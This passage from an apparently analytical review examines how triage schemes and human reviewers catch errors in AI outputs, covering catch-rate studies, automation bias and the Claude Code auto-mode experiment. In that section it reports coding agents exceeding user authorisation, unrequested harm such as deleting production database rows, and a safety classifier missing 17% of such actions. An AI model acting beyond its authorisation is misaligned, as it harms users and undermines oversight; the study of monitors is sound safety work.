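All the correlations have the expected sign, but most are weak. The combined score accounts for about 21% of the variation in accuracy for political texts, 6% for legal texts and 3% for medical texts. These figures may be slightly too high, because the weights were fitted to the same answers.

Each text then went into one of three tiers based on its score. The last two columns of the next table are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming that reviewers pick texts at random within each tier.

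| Texts | Tier | Number | Accuracy | Verification rate | Errors | Errors nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Top | 129 | 77.5% | 15% | 29 | 25 |
| | Middle | 138 | 68.8% | 60% | 43 | 17 |
| | Bottom | 123 | 51.2% | 95% | 60 | 3 |
| Political | Top | 245 | 96.3% | 15% | 9 | 8 |
| | Middle | 186 | 76.3% | 60% | 44 | 18 |
| | Bottom | 213 | 49.8% | 95% | 107 | 5 |
| Medical | Top | 410 | 86.3% | 15% | 56 | 48 |
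| | Middle | 261 | 32.6% | 60% | 176 | 70 |
| | Bottom | 329 | 57.1% | 95% | 141 | 7 |

Zhao and Liu report that the scheme reduces checking by 44.6% "while maintaining quality". The saving follows directly from the tier sizes and the preset rates. For the legal texts, the number of checks is

129 × 0.15 + 138 × 0.60 + 123 × 0.95 = 219

which is 56.2% of the 390 texts, a saving of 43.8%. The savings for the political and medical texts are 45.5% and 46.9%, so the average of the three is 45.4%, not 44.6%.

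The calculated saving doesn't depend on whether the signal works, since sorting the texts at random into tiers of the same sizes would have given the same result. The calculation also counts every check as equal work, though nobody timed the checks. If texts in the bottom tier took twice as long to check as the others, the saving on the legal texts would fall from 43.8% to about 35%.

### The errors left in the data

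As evidence of quality, Zhao and Liu point out that accuracy in the top tier was 11 to 24 percentage points higher than in the whole dataset. This shows that the score found a group of more reliable texts, but it doesn't describe the quality of the finished dataset. They don't report residual error, but the tier table is enough to calculate it for any assumed catch rate. With perfect reviewers, the residual error for the legal texts is

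R = (129 × 22.5% × 85% + 138 × 31.2% × 40% + 123 × 48.8% × 5%) / 390

= (24.7 + 17.2 + 3.0) / 390 = 11.5%

Random checking is the natural comparison. About 33.8% of the legal labels were wrong, so leaving a random 43.8% of texts unchecked would leave 14.8% of all labels wrong. The same calculations for the other texts, and for reviewers who catch 70% of errors, give these residual error rates:

| Texts | No review | Random checking, perfect reviewers | Triage, perfect reviewers | Triage, 70% catch rate | Full review, 70% catch rate |
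|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.8% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 10.2% |
| Political | 24.8% | 11.3% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| Medical | 37.3% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 19.9% | 11.2% |

The signal is useful, especially for the political texts, where triage leaves less than half as many errors as random checking. But triage does not match full review, which would leave no errors if reviewers were perfect. Triage would meet a fixed limit of 5% only for the political texts, and only if reviewers caught nearly every error they saw.

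Perfect reviewers are especially hard to imagine for the legal texts, because the right answer is the Supreme Court's decision, which a reviewer can't find in a transcript of the oral arguments. Reviewers who didn't look up the decision would have to predict it, as the models did.

The medical results also show that a statistically significant correlation does not guarantee a useful ordering of tiers. Only 32.6% of labels in the middle tier were right, compared with 57.1% in the bottom tier, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart. The scheme therefore checked only 60% of the middle tier, which was the worst, but 95% of the bottom tier. Swapping these two rates would have reduced the number of checks from 531 to 507 and the residual error from 12.5% to 11.3%. Partial rates are rarely optimal, and applying the original 531 checks to the worst tier first would have left 8.1% of labels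 wrong. A team would need an audit sample to discover that its tiers were in the wrong order.

The formula for choosing the thresholds has a separate problem. It gives the expected cost of errors as

Σ Eₜ × (1 − Vₜ) × Rₜ

where Eₜ is a tier's error rate, Vₜ its verification rate and Rₜ the cost of an error. The tier's size is missing, so a tier of 10 texts counts as much as a tier of 1,000. If each error costs 1, the formula gives 0.34 for the legal texts, about three times the correct value of 0.115 per text. Because the formula for the cost of checking does include tier size, minimising the sum of the two can lead to the wrong thresholds.

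### Patient messages with an oracle reviewer

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, simulated a simpler scheme with 300 messages from an online medical service. A pair of models assigned each message to one of four responses: self-care, a routine appointment, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, or emergency care. The scheme automatically accepted the label if both models agreed, and otherwise sent the message to an "oracle", an imaginary reviewer who is always right. The five pairs of models disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages.

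With the oracle, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 0.708, averaged over the four labels, compared with 0.464 for the better model alone. But the two models agreed on the wrong label for 75 of the 172 messages they agreed on, so 25% of all messages would be mislabeled even with the oracle. Across the five model pairs, this share ranges from 25% to 30%. If reviewers were right about only 70% of the disputed messages, the first pair's error rate would rise to 38%. Zhou and Li call the oracle result an upper bound and note that real clinicians may be less consistent, because disputed messages are more often ambiguous.

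Agreement between the models was much more reliable for some labels than for others. When both models chose self-care, they were right 91% to 98% of the time, but when both chose review within 24 to 48 hours, they were right only 24% to 27% of the time. A safer scheme would auto-accept only the agreed self-care labels, which cover 16% to 25% of messages. If reviewers labeled the rest perfectly, 0.3% to 2.3% of all messages would end up with the wrong label. Each of these errors could be serious, because it would leave a patient who needed a clinician without one.

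Most of the other errors were too cautious. GPT-4o-mini underestimated the urgency of only 16 of the 300 messages, so at least 59 of the 75 wrong labels it shared with Llama were overestimates. Auto-accepting such a label saves a triage check but may create an unnecessary appointment, and the simulation doesn't count the work that appointment would take.

The reference labels came from two researchers rather than clinicians, and the models were small or fairly old. Stronger models would probably make fewer errors, but their agreement would still need testing separately for each label.

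### Knowing when to stop

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) also reports a figure of 44.6%, but for the share of cases that people review rather than skip. The task was to decide whether each change in a cancer patient's drugs began a new "line of therapy", or stage of treatment. Clinicians had already decided this for 136 people with multiple myeloma. GPT-5-mini made 56 mistakes on 780 changes. A patient counted as correct only if every change was right, and roughly 30% of patients had at least one error.

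The method estimates confidence from clinicians' earlier corrections. It groups similar changes together, such as adding or removing a drug, and estimates the chance that the model's decision is wrong as

p = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

where n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have checked, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate. If clinicians have overturned 3 of 16 similar decisions and the starting estimate is 30%, p is 21%. Multiplying the values of 1 − p for all of a patient's changes gives the chance that the whole record is right. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores, and their decisions then update the scores and go into the model's prompt as examples.

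In 100 simulated groups of 100 patients, this order reduced the residual error to 5% after clinicians had reviewed 44.6% of patients on average. Ordering patients by the model's stated confidence required reviewing 62.2% of them, and random order required 81.9%. Reviewing only patients with errors, which would require knowing the answers, took 29.8%. Stated confidence did fairly badly because 96% of its scores were 8 or more out of 10, so that order depended mostly on how many drug changes a patient had.

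A real team couldn't stop at 44.6%, because it wouldn't know that the residual error had reached 5%. It could stop when the method's estimate fell to 5%, typically after reviewing 56% of patients. By then the actual residual error was 2.1%, and it didn't exceed 5% in any simulated group. The team could therefore skip reviewing about 44% of patients, instead of 55%. If it had used stated confidence as the guide, it would have had to review 84% of patients.

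Oni and colleagues assume the clinicians' decisions are always right. If clinicians caught the errors in only 70% of the affected records, even reviewing every patient would leave about 9% of the records wrong, so no review order could meet the 5% limit.

### Simulating reviewers who miss errors

Reviewers also need to be able to fix the errors they see. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this with 720 answers based on financial reports and scientific papers, half of them deliberately wrong. With capacity to review 20% of the answers, ranking by risk alone left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, as did a ranking that also considered severity and ease of correction. But simple rules could correct only about 43 of the errors selected by risk alone, compared with 102 of those selected by the broader ranking. This left 88% of the wrong answers uncorrected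 with risk alone and 72% with the broader ranking.

Despite this gain, the broader ranking prioritised errors that were easy to fix, such as wrong numbers, and selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. The experiment used artificial errors and no human reviewers, so it shows only that the choice of ranking can matter after errors are detected.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviewers who sometimes fail. SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Its payment error rate is the total amount overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, which the federal government has so far paid in full. The simulation applied three kinds of review to household records from 2024 in which government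 auditors had already identified the errors:

- **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error. Reviewers then search chosen parts of each file, such as earned income. Searching one part takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in it.
- **AI flags.** A language model points to specific discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors that are visible in the file, and 80% of its flags are real errors. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check.
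- **Both.** Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases that have no flags.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below the limit, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both risk scores and the combined method succeeded, risk scores typically required about seven times as much checking effort.

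Chohlas-Wood created the flags by taking the known errors, leaving some out at random and adding false alarms. No language model read any case files. The cost advantage therefore follows partly from the assumptions. A reviewer who checks 12 flags an hour corrects about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). A reviewer who searches six parts of files an hour can succeed in only three on average, even if every part contains an error.

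The assumed times may also make risk scores look worse than they are. The paper describes a real case in which experienced staff checked earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for the same checks. Halving the search time reduced the cost ratio from about 7 to 3.5. Raising the success rate of searches from 50% to 80% reduced it to 2.8.

The next table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions each method brought below 6% when one assumption changed.

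| Assumption | AI flags | Risk scores | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| AI flags all visible errors | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct all flagged errors | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| Searches succeed 80% of the time | 19 | 27 | 27 |

If reviewers corrected only 60% of the flagged errors, the combined method would bring fewer jurisdictions below the limit than risk scores alone. Its reviewers never search a flagged case for other errors, so if they mishandle the flag, the case isn't checked again. If the AI misses an error and the case has no other flags, reviewers can still find the error in a later search. The human catch rate therefore matters slightly more here than the AI's detection rate.

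This kind of simulation is most useful for ranking policies, because it can test them on the same cases and show which assumptions would change the order. Under every set of assumptions, the combined method took less checking effort than risk scores in most of the jurisdictions where both reached the 6% error limit. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because risk scores typically took between 2.5 and 14 times as much effort, depending on the assumptions. The simulation can't predict a state's actual error rate or staff time, because those depend on how well a real AI system and real reviewers perform. The starting error rates are also uncertain, and were generally a few percentage points below the official ones, which made the limit easier to reach.

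### Calling a second person when the first disagrees with the AI

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses decisions that people really made to simulate a scheme in which a person and an AI judge each yes-or-no case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides. A person judges every case, so the scheme never accepts an AI answer automatically. It saves work only compared with methods that use several people per case, such as having two radiologists read every mammogram.

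If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, the scheme's accuracy and the number of people needed per case are

Accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

People per case = 2 − [ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)]

The three terms in the first formula cover the ways to reach a right answer. Either the first person and the AI are both right, or only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85% of the time, the scheme is right 91.2% of the time and needs an average of 1.29 people per case. A majority vote among people alone, with a third person called only when the first two disagree, would be right 89.6% of the time and need an average of 2.32 people per case.

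Real mistakes are not independent, so Berger and colleagues also tested the scheme on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested. They tried every pair of people on each case. The scheme was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

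However, the AI alone was more accurate than the scheme on all six datasets. Berger and colleagues argue for the scheme mainly on grounds of accountability, because a person approves every final answer. Their theory suggests that the scheme can be more accurate than both the AI and the majority vote when people and the AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

The follow-up *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets. The scheme was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than letting one person decide after seeing the AI's answer. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

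These data also show how well people settle disputed cases. When the first person disagreed with the AI, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time if it was right, but disagreed with it only 47% of the time if it was wrong, slightly worse than a coin toss. The second person had not seen the AI's answer, so deference can't explain this result. More likely, cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too.

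Assuming perfect reviewers would have hidden more than half of the remaining errors. On average, the AI was wrong in about 23% of cases, and the first person disagreed with it in most of these, or 13% of all cases. A perfect second person would have corrected all of those, leaving about 10% of cases wrong. The real second people failed to correct the AI in about 7% of all cases and overruled it in about 6% where it was right, so the total was about 23%. Trained specialists might do better, because many of the participants were members of the public, and in one dataset people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

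## Experiments on how many errors reviewers catch

In Berger and colleagues' simulations, the people who settled disputes had judged each case from scratch. In most triage schemes, a reviewer instead decides whether to approve output the AI has already produced. Researchers can measure how well reviewers do this by planting errors and counting how many they catch. In published results, the share caught ranges from about one in seven to nine in ten, depending on the task, how rare the errors are and what the reviewer can compare the output with.

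### The Claude Code experiment

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for programming. It can run commands on a user's computer, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve them. In auto mode, a second AI model (a classifier) decides whether to block a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes.

The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The classifier judged the same commands, with these results:

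| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Blocking every command that either one flagged would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, as in Berger and colleagues' data. This weakens the case for having people check what an automated filter has already passed.

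Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than from how long they had worked.

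The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often subtler. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode was safe, and it doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands.

Because each tester saw only one planted command, the average cannot show whether one tester in seven read every prompt carefully or every tester read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, an organisation should find out who its careful reviewers are. In the second, another reviewer would catch some of what the first one missed. Giving each tester several planted commands would have distinguished the two cases.

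The classifier's 89% also applies only to this test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an earlier version, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded the user's authorisation. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. The article warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The programmer Simon Willison similarly cautioned that 11% of the dangerous commands in the newer test would still have got through.

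### Approvals and harm in real use

Anthropic also reported that ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. The gap may mean that users read plans more carefully, but it doesn't measure how many errors they catch. Nearly all commands are probably safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan that contains no errors because they prefer another approach.

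Other figures are clearer signs that users find the prompts tiresome. About 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. If an organisation requires a human check on every output, its staff may find ways to avoid most of the checks.

To compare actual harm, Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

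These results agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different skills and tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than the other, that mode would look safer than it was.

### Rare errors and the prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied how it affects people who label data.

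They first reanalysed two experiments in which students looked at images of white blood cells and decided whether each was a cancerous "blast" cell. The students knew what share of the cells in each block were cancerous but received no feedback on their answers. In one experiment, 39 students each worked through blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% cancerous cells in random order. When cancerous cells were rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In the other experiment, students who worked through blocks with 10% cancerous cells missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

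Part of this effect is a sensible response to uncertainty. Suppose a cell looks equally typical of cancerous and non-cancerous cells. If half of all cells are cancerous, it has a 50% chance of being cancerous, but if only one in ten is, the chance is 10%, and a person who wants to be right as often as possible should say it isn't cancerous. This reduces total errors but increases misses, so it does more harm than good when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

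Asking more people can make the problem worse. If each reviewer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority's calculated catch rate is higher than a single reviewer's rate, p, when p is above 0.5 and lower when p is below it. If each reviewer caught 70% of cancerous cells, a majority of seven would catch 87%. At the students' rate of 48.9%, it would catch about 47.6%. In the real votes at 10% prevalence, the majority of seven also missed more cancerous cells than one student did on average. In triage, adding a second or third reviewer and taking a majority vote may therefore not help catch more errors in a tier where errors are rare. A rule that acts on any single objection would catch more, but it would also raise more false alarms.

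### Better feedback and probability answers

Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Only 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. A third of the images users saw were test items with known answers, which gave them feedback and determined their score. For some users 20% of the test items were cancerous, and for others 50%. Some users answered yes or no, while others stated a probability. The researchers assigned users to the four combinations at random.

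Balanced feedback reduced misses on the unlabelled cells but increased false alarms, even though the share of those cells that were cancerous hadn't changed. It made people more willing to call a cell cancerous without necessarily making them better at telling the cells apart. In triage, the same shift would lead reviewers to catch more errors but also to wrongly change more correct outputs.

With 20% feedback, the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined people's answers:

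| Labels | Cancerous cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes or no, or a probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated probability | about 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, each recalibrated, then recalibrated as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

Recalibration used the test items to correct people's probabilities with the formula

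ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. The number β moves all the answers up or down, and α pushes them apart or together.

Correcting each person separately increased the misses, probably because only one in five cells is cancerous, so a person who can't tell the cells apart very well should rarely be more than 50% sure that a cell is cancerous. The average of nine cautious answers is still cautious, even though nine people leaning the same way are much stronger evidence than one. In one set of group labels, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. The group correction moved many of these above 50%.

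Out of 1,000 cells, 200 of them cancerous, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image would miss 56 cancerous cells. Combining the fully recalibrated probabilities would miss 18 and raise about 24 false alarms, but it requires nine answers per image and a stock of test items, which few teams could manage for every output. The choice of method also matters for teams that train their next model on reviewers' decisions, as CépiDc does. An image classifier trained on the nine-person yes-or-no labels still missed 24% of cancerous cells.

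### Error-rich queues and near-perfect tiers

The prevalence effect favours triage in one way, because reviewers who see errors more often should miss a smaller share of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, 6% of all outputs are wrong, compared with about 15% of those that tiered review sends to people. If reviewers caught 50% of errors under full review and 71% of errors in the outputs sent to them under tiered review, both plans would leave the same number of errors. The size of this gain is hypothetical, because Epping and colleagues varied the share of cancerous cells, not the share of mistakes in AI outputs.

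Claude Code's auto mode also gives human reviewers a queue with a higher share of likely problems. It goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People then step in when the agent has been attempting actions the classifier considers dangerous, instead of approving long runs of safe commands.

Errors are hardest to catch in audits of the auto-accept tier, because they are rare there and auditors expect the outputs to be correct. If 1% of the outputs are wrong and auditors catch half of those errors, they will report an error rate of 0.5%. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 outputs would normally show that the rate is below 1%, but if auditors miss half the errors, it shows only that the rate is below about 2%. A team can correct for this if it knows what share of errors auditors catch, which it can estimate by planting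 errors. It can also mix the audited outputs into the main queue without showing which tier they came from, so that auditors don't expect them to be correct.

Expectation may also explain part of the decline in Anthropic's experiment. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, even if they aren't tired. Zhang and colleagues' simulated reviewers lost accuracy through fatigue. Anthropic's data are compatible with that but can't separate fatigue from habit or expectation. The distinction matters because a break would help a tired reviewer, while a reviewer who no longer expects errors needs to see some errors.

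### Automation bias

Seeing the AI's answer can make reviewers catch fewer errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following incorrect advice and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Triage makes the second kind more likely when reviewers treat the absence of a flag as evidence that an output is correct.

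Dratsch and colleagues measured the first kind in an experiment with 27 radiologists, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). The radiologists rated 40 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggestion said to come from an AI. In 12 cases the suggestion was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

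Experience therefore helped, but not nearly enough. The drop may overstate the damage from bad advice, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, which may have improved the ratings, instead of with no suggestion. Telling reviewers that advice comes from a machine may not protect them either. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

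Other studies report much lower rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people followed incorrect advice from an AI system at rates of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% at West Point, the US military academy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% cut-off, but the expert then moved to the wrong side to agree with incorrect advice.

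These rates aren't comparable with the radiologists' results. The 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so 7% is not the chance that an expert will give in to wrong advice. A fairer summary is that the advice led experts to correct 29 errors and make 38 new ones. Time pressure did not change how often experts gave in to wrong advice, but when they gave in under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

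The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people checking AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. A review screen with a one-click "approve" button and a long correction form therefore gives reviewers a reason to let errors through.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025), which reports on this kind of annotation task, found that people's attitudes to AI also affected their corrections. Those with more negative views changed more suggestions, including more that were already correct, but were still more accurate overall. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens did not affect how people handled the next seven. This seems to conflict with other research, cited in the safety report, in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. Three screens may be too few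 to create a lasting impression.

### Whether to show the AI's answer or its score

Reviewers can't defer to an AI answer they haven't seen. A compromise called cognitive forcing asks them to decide before they see it. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found this reduces over-reliance. Some over-reliance remains, since the pathology experts recorded their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct judgments.

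Hiding the AI's answer also means the reviewer has to do the whole task again, which may take most of the effort that the AI was supposed to save. CépiDc accepts this extra work for the certificates its coders check. Hiding the answer makes most sense for audit and calibration samples. Reviewers who work independently can still miss many errors, as Berger and colleagues' data showed.

The same summary in *Trusting the Tool* reports that when reviewers do see the answer, adding an explanation can increase over-reliance, but reduces it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. For example, a highlighted passage in the source document lets a reviewer test a claim in seconds, whereas a paragraph of fluent reasoning may only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

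Showing a confidence score is risky for a different reason. A reviewer who is told that an output is 98% likely to be right also learns that errors are rare among such outputs, and the students who knew that cancerous cells were rare missed about half of them. A well-calibrated score could still help reviewers decide how long to spend on each output.

An overconfident score might make a reviewer check less and miss more errors, as happened in Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer when the prompt gave the error rate as 3% instead of 30%. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the misses came from not looking. In 29 of 40 reviews, it looked up nothing. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the number as unverified and then checked nothing.

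People may react differently, but the result is a reason to test whether a warning changes what reviewers check, rather than what they say about the score. It is probably safest to use the score to build the queue and leave it off the review screen.

### How long a check takes

Review can take a large part of the time that the original work would have taken. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from professional jobs. Lijo uses its figures to estimate how much time AI could save if an expert reviewed every draft. On average, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 writes one in about 4.5 minutes. If every draft were acceptable, the work would be at most

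404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.6

times as fast. GPT-5's drafts were rated better than the expert's own work only 39% of the time. If the expert had to redo all the others from scratch, the work would be only 1.12 times as fast.

Models better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, would raise the lower figure. They would barely change the upper one, because nearly all the remaining time is review. Triage could raise the upper figure from 3.6 to about 6.8 if half of the drafts could safely skip review. The GDPval calculation assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft and uses the time experts took to grade outputs as the review time, so neither figure describes an ordinary workplace exactly.

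A shorter working time may just mean less checking. Lijo reworks an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who chose a task because GPT-4 handled it badly and gave it to consultants.

| Group | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

The consultants with AI saved 7 to 12 minutes but gave many more wrong answers. By Lijo's calculation, AI saved time overall only if finding and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes. The overview of prompting was associated with more errors, so training people to use a tool is not the same as training them to check its output. The results are consistent with the consultants trusting the AI too much, but they may also have checked little because the experiment's stakes were low.

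Editing time is an even weaker guide to the catch rate. Tandem Health, which sells an AI scribe, reports a median editing time of 93 seconds for a full clinical note in *New Capio research report shows Tandem’s AI scribe cuts documentation time*. A clinician might spend 93 seconds on a note because it was nearly perfect or because the clinician didn't compare it with the conversation, and only a separate search for errors could show which.

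Lijo's AI reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one look-up, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. The first look-up was worth the most, because the reviewer picked the line with the error about twice as often as chance would predict. The reviewer caught 89% of figures copied from another company, which left a visible duplicate, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of error, such as swapped digits. A catch rate measured with conspicuous planted errors will therefore be too high for subtle ones.

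### Clinicians and an automated reviewer on the same notes

One comparison seems to show that clinicians miss three-quarters of the errors in AI-written notes. They found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The figures come from a preprint by Bergman, Liu and colleagues, *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, posted on medRxiv on 21 August 2026. It covers 385 simulated consultations in five countries, each with an AI note and a clinician's note. According to Fox and colleagues, all the authors were affiliated with the company whose product they evaluated.

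Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *One note in three* that Bergman and colleagues deliberately used two methods with different sensitivity to put limits around the error rate, so the numbers do not amount to a catch rate of 25%. Some of the automated reviewer's extra findings may be errors that the clinicians missed, but others may be false alarms or details that a clinician would not call an error.

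*One note in three* shows how much the definition of an error can matter. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and had AI models look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. They gave 1,295 of the suspected errors to one reviewing model twice. It confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction to reject any suspicion it reasonably could, and 79.0% under a lenient one. A fourfold gap between two reviewers could therefore come from their standards alone, even if both noticed the same things.

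Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know what is wrong. Fox and colleagues report that published human detection rates range from about 25% to 92%, with higher rates on easier tasks. In the one comparison where physicians reviewed text without the source document, they caught a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. A reviewer who has only the finished note can notice that it is odd or inconsistent but often cannot know what the patient said.

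People may still be useful for finding omissions, which AI judges handle badly. In a planted-error study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A scheme that relies on an AI judge to select notes for review would send few omissions to people, so it would also need random checks in which reviewers have the recording or transcript.

### Showing reviewers where to look and why

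The most promising tested remedy is to help reviewers find the evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a defendant who has not responded. Some had an AI assistant that cited the relevant parts of the documents. Compared with those who didn't, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance when the lender wrote off the debt, 47% fewer about the last payment and the time limit for suing, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

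They were also faster, saving between 24% and 34% of the review time, although the saving was not statistically significant for two of the requirements. Catching more errors in less time is unusual, since most ways of raising the catch rate take longer. Citations probably helped because much of a document check is searching, and a citation shortens the search while leaving the judgment to the person. But these reviewers were checking legal filings, not the AI's own work. If the AI writes a false claim and cites a passage that seems to support it, the citation could make reviewers less likely to catch the error.

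Giving a reason for a flag could help reviewers as a citation does, by narrowing what they have to check. A reviewer told to "check whether the note records the penicillin allergy" can look for one fact, instead of searching the whole note because it was flagged as "low confidence". The fact-checking method for clinical notes described earlier produces specific reasons like this, and Chohlas-Wood's simulation assumed that such flags would make reviewers faster and more successful. A direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same flagged outputs, including some false flags, and show only one group the reasons.

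The nearest evidence comes from the human checks in *One note in three*. Two clinicians reviewed 33 specific errors that the AI panel had confirmed and agreed with 32 of them. But they also accepted all 13 suspected errors that the panel had rejected. Fox and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the panel's strict standard, which did not count real but minor problems, and they may well be right. However, the sample included no suspected errors known to be false, so it cannot show whether the clinicians would have rejected a bad flag. Giving reviewers the reasons for a flag might help them confirm real errors but also persuade them to change correct outputs.

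## Clinical trials of AI-set review levels in medical imaging

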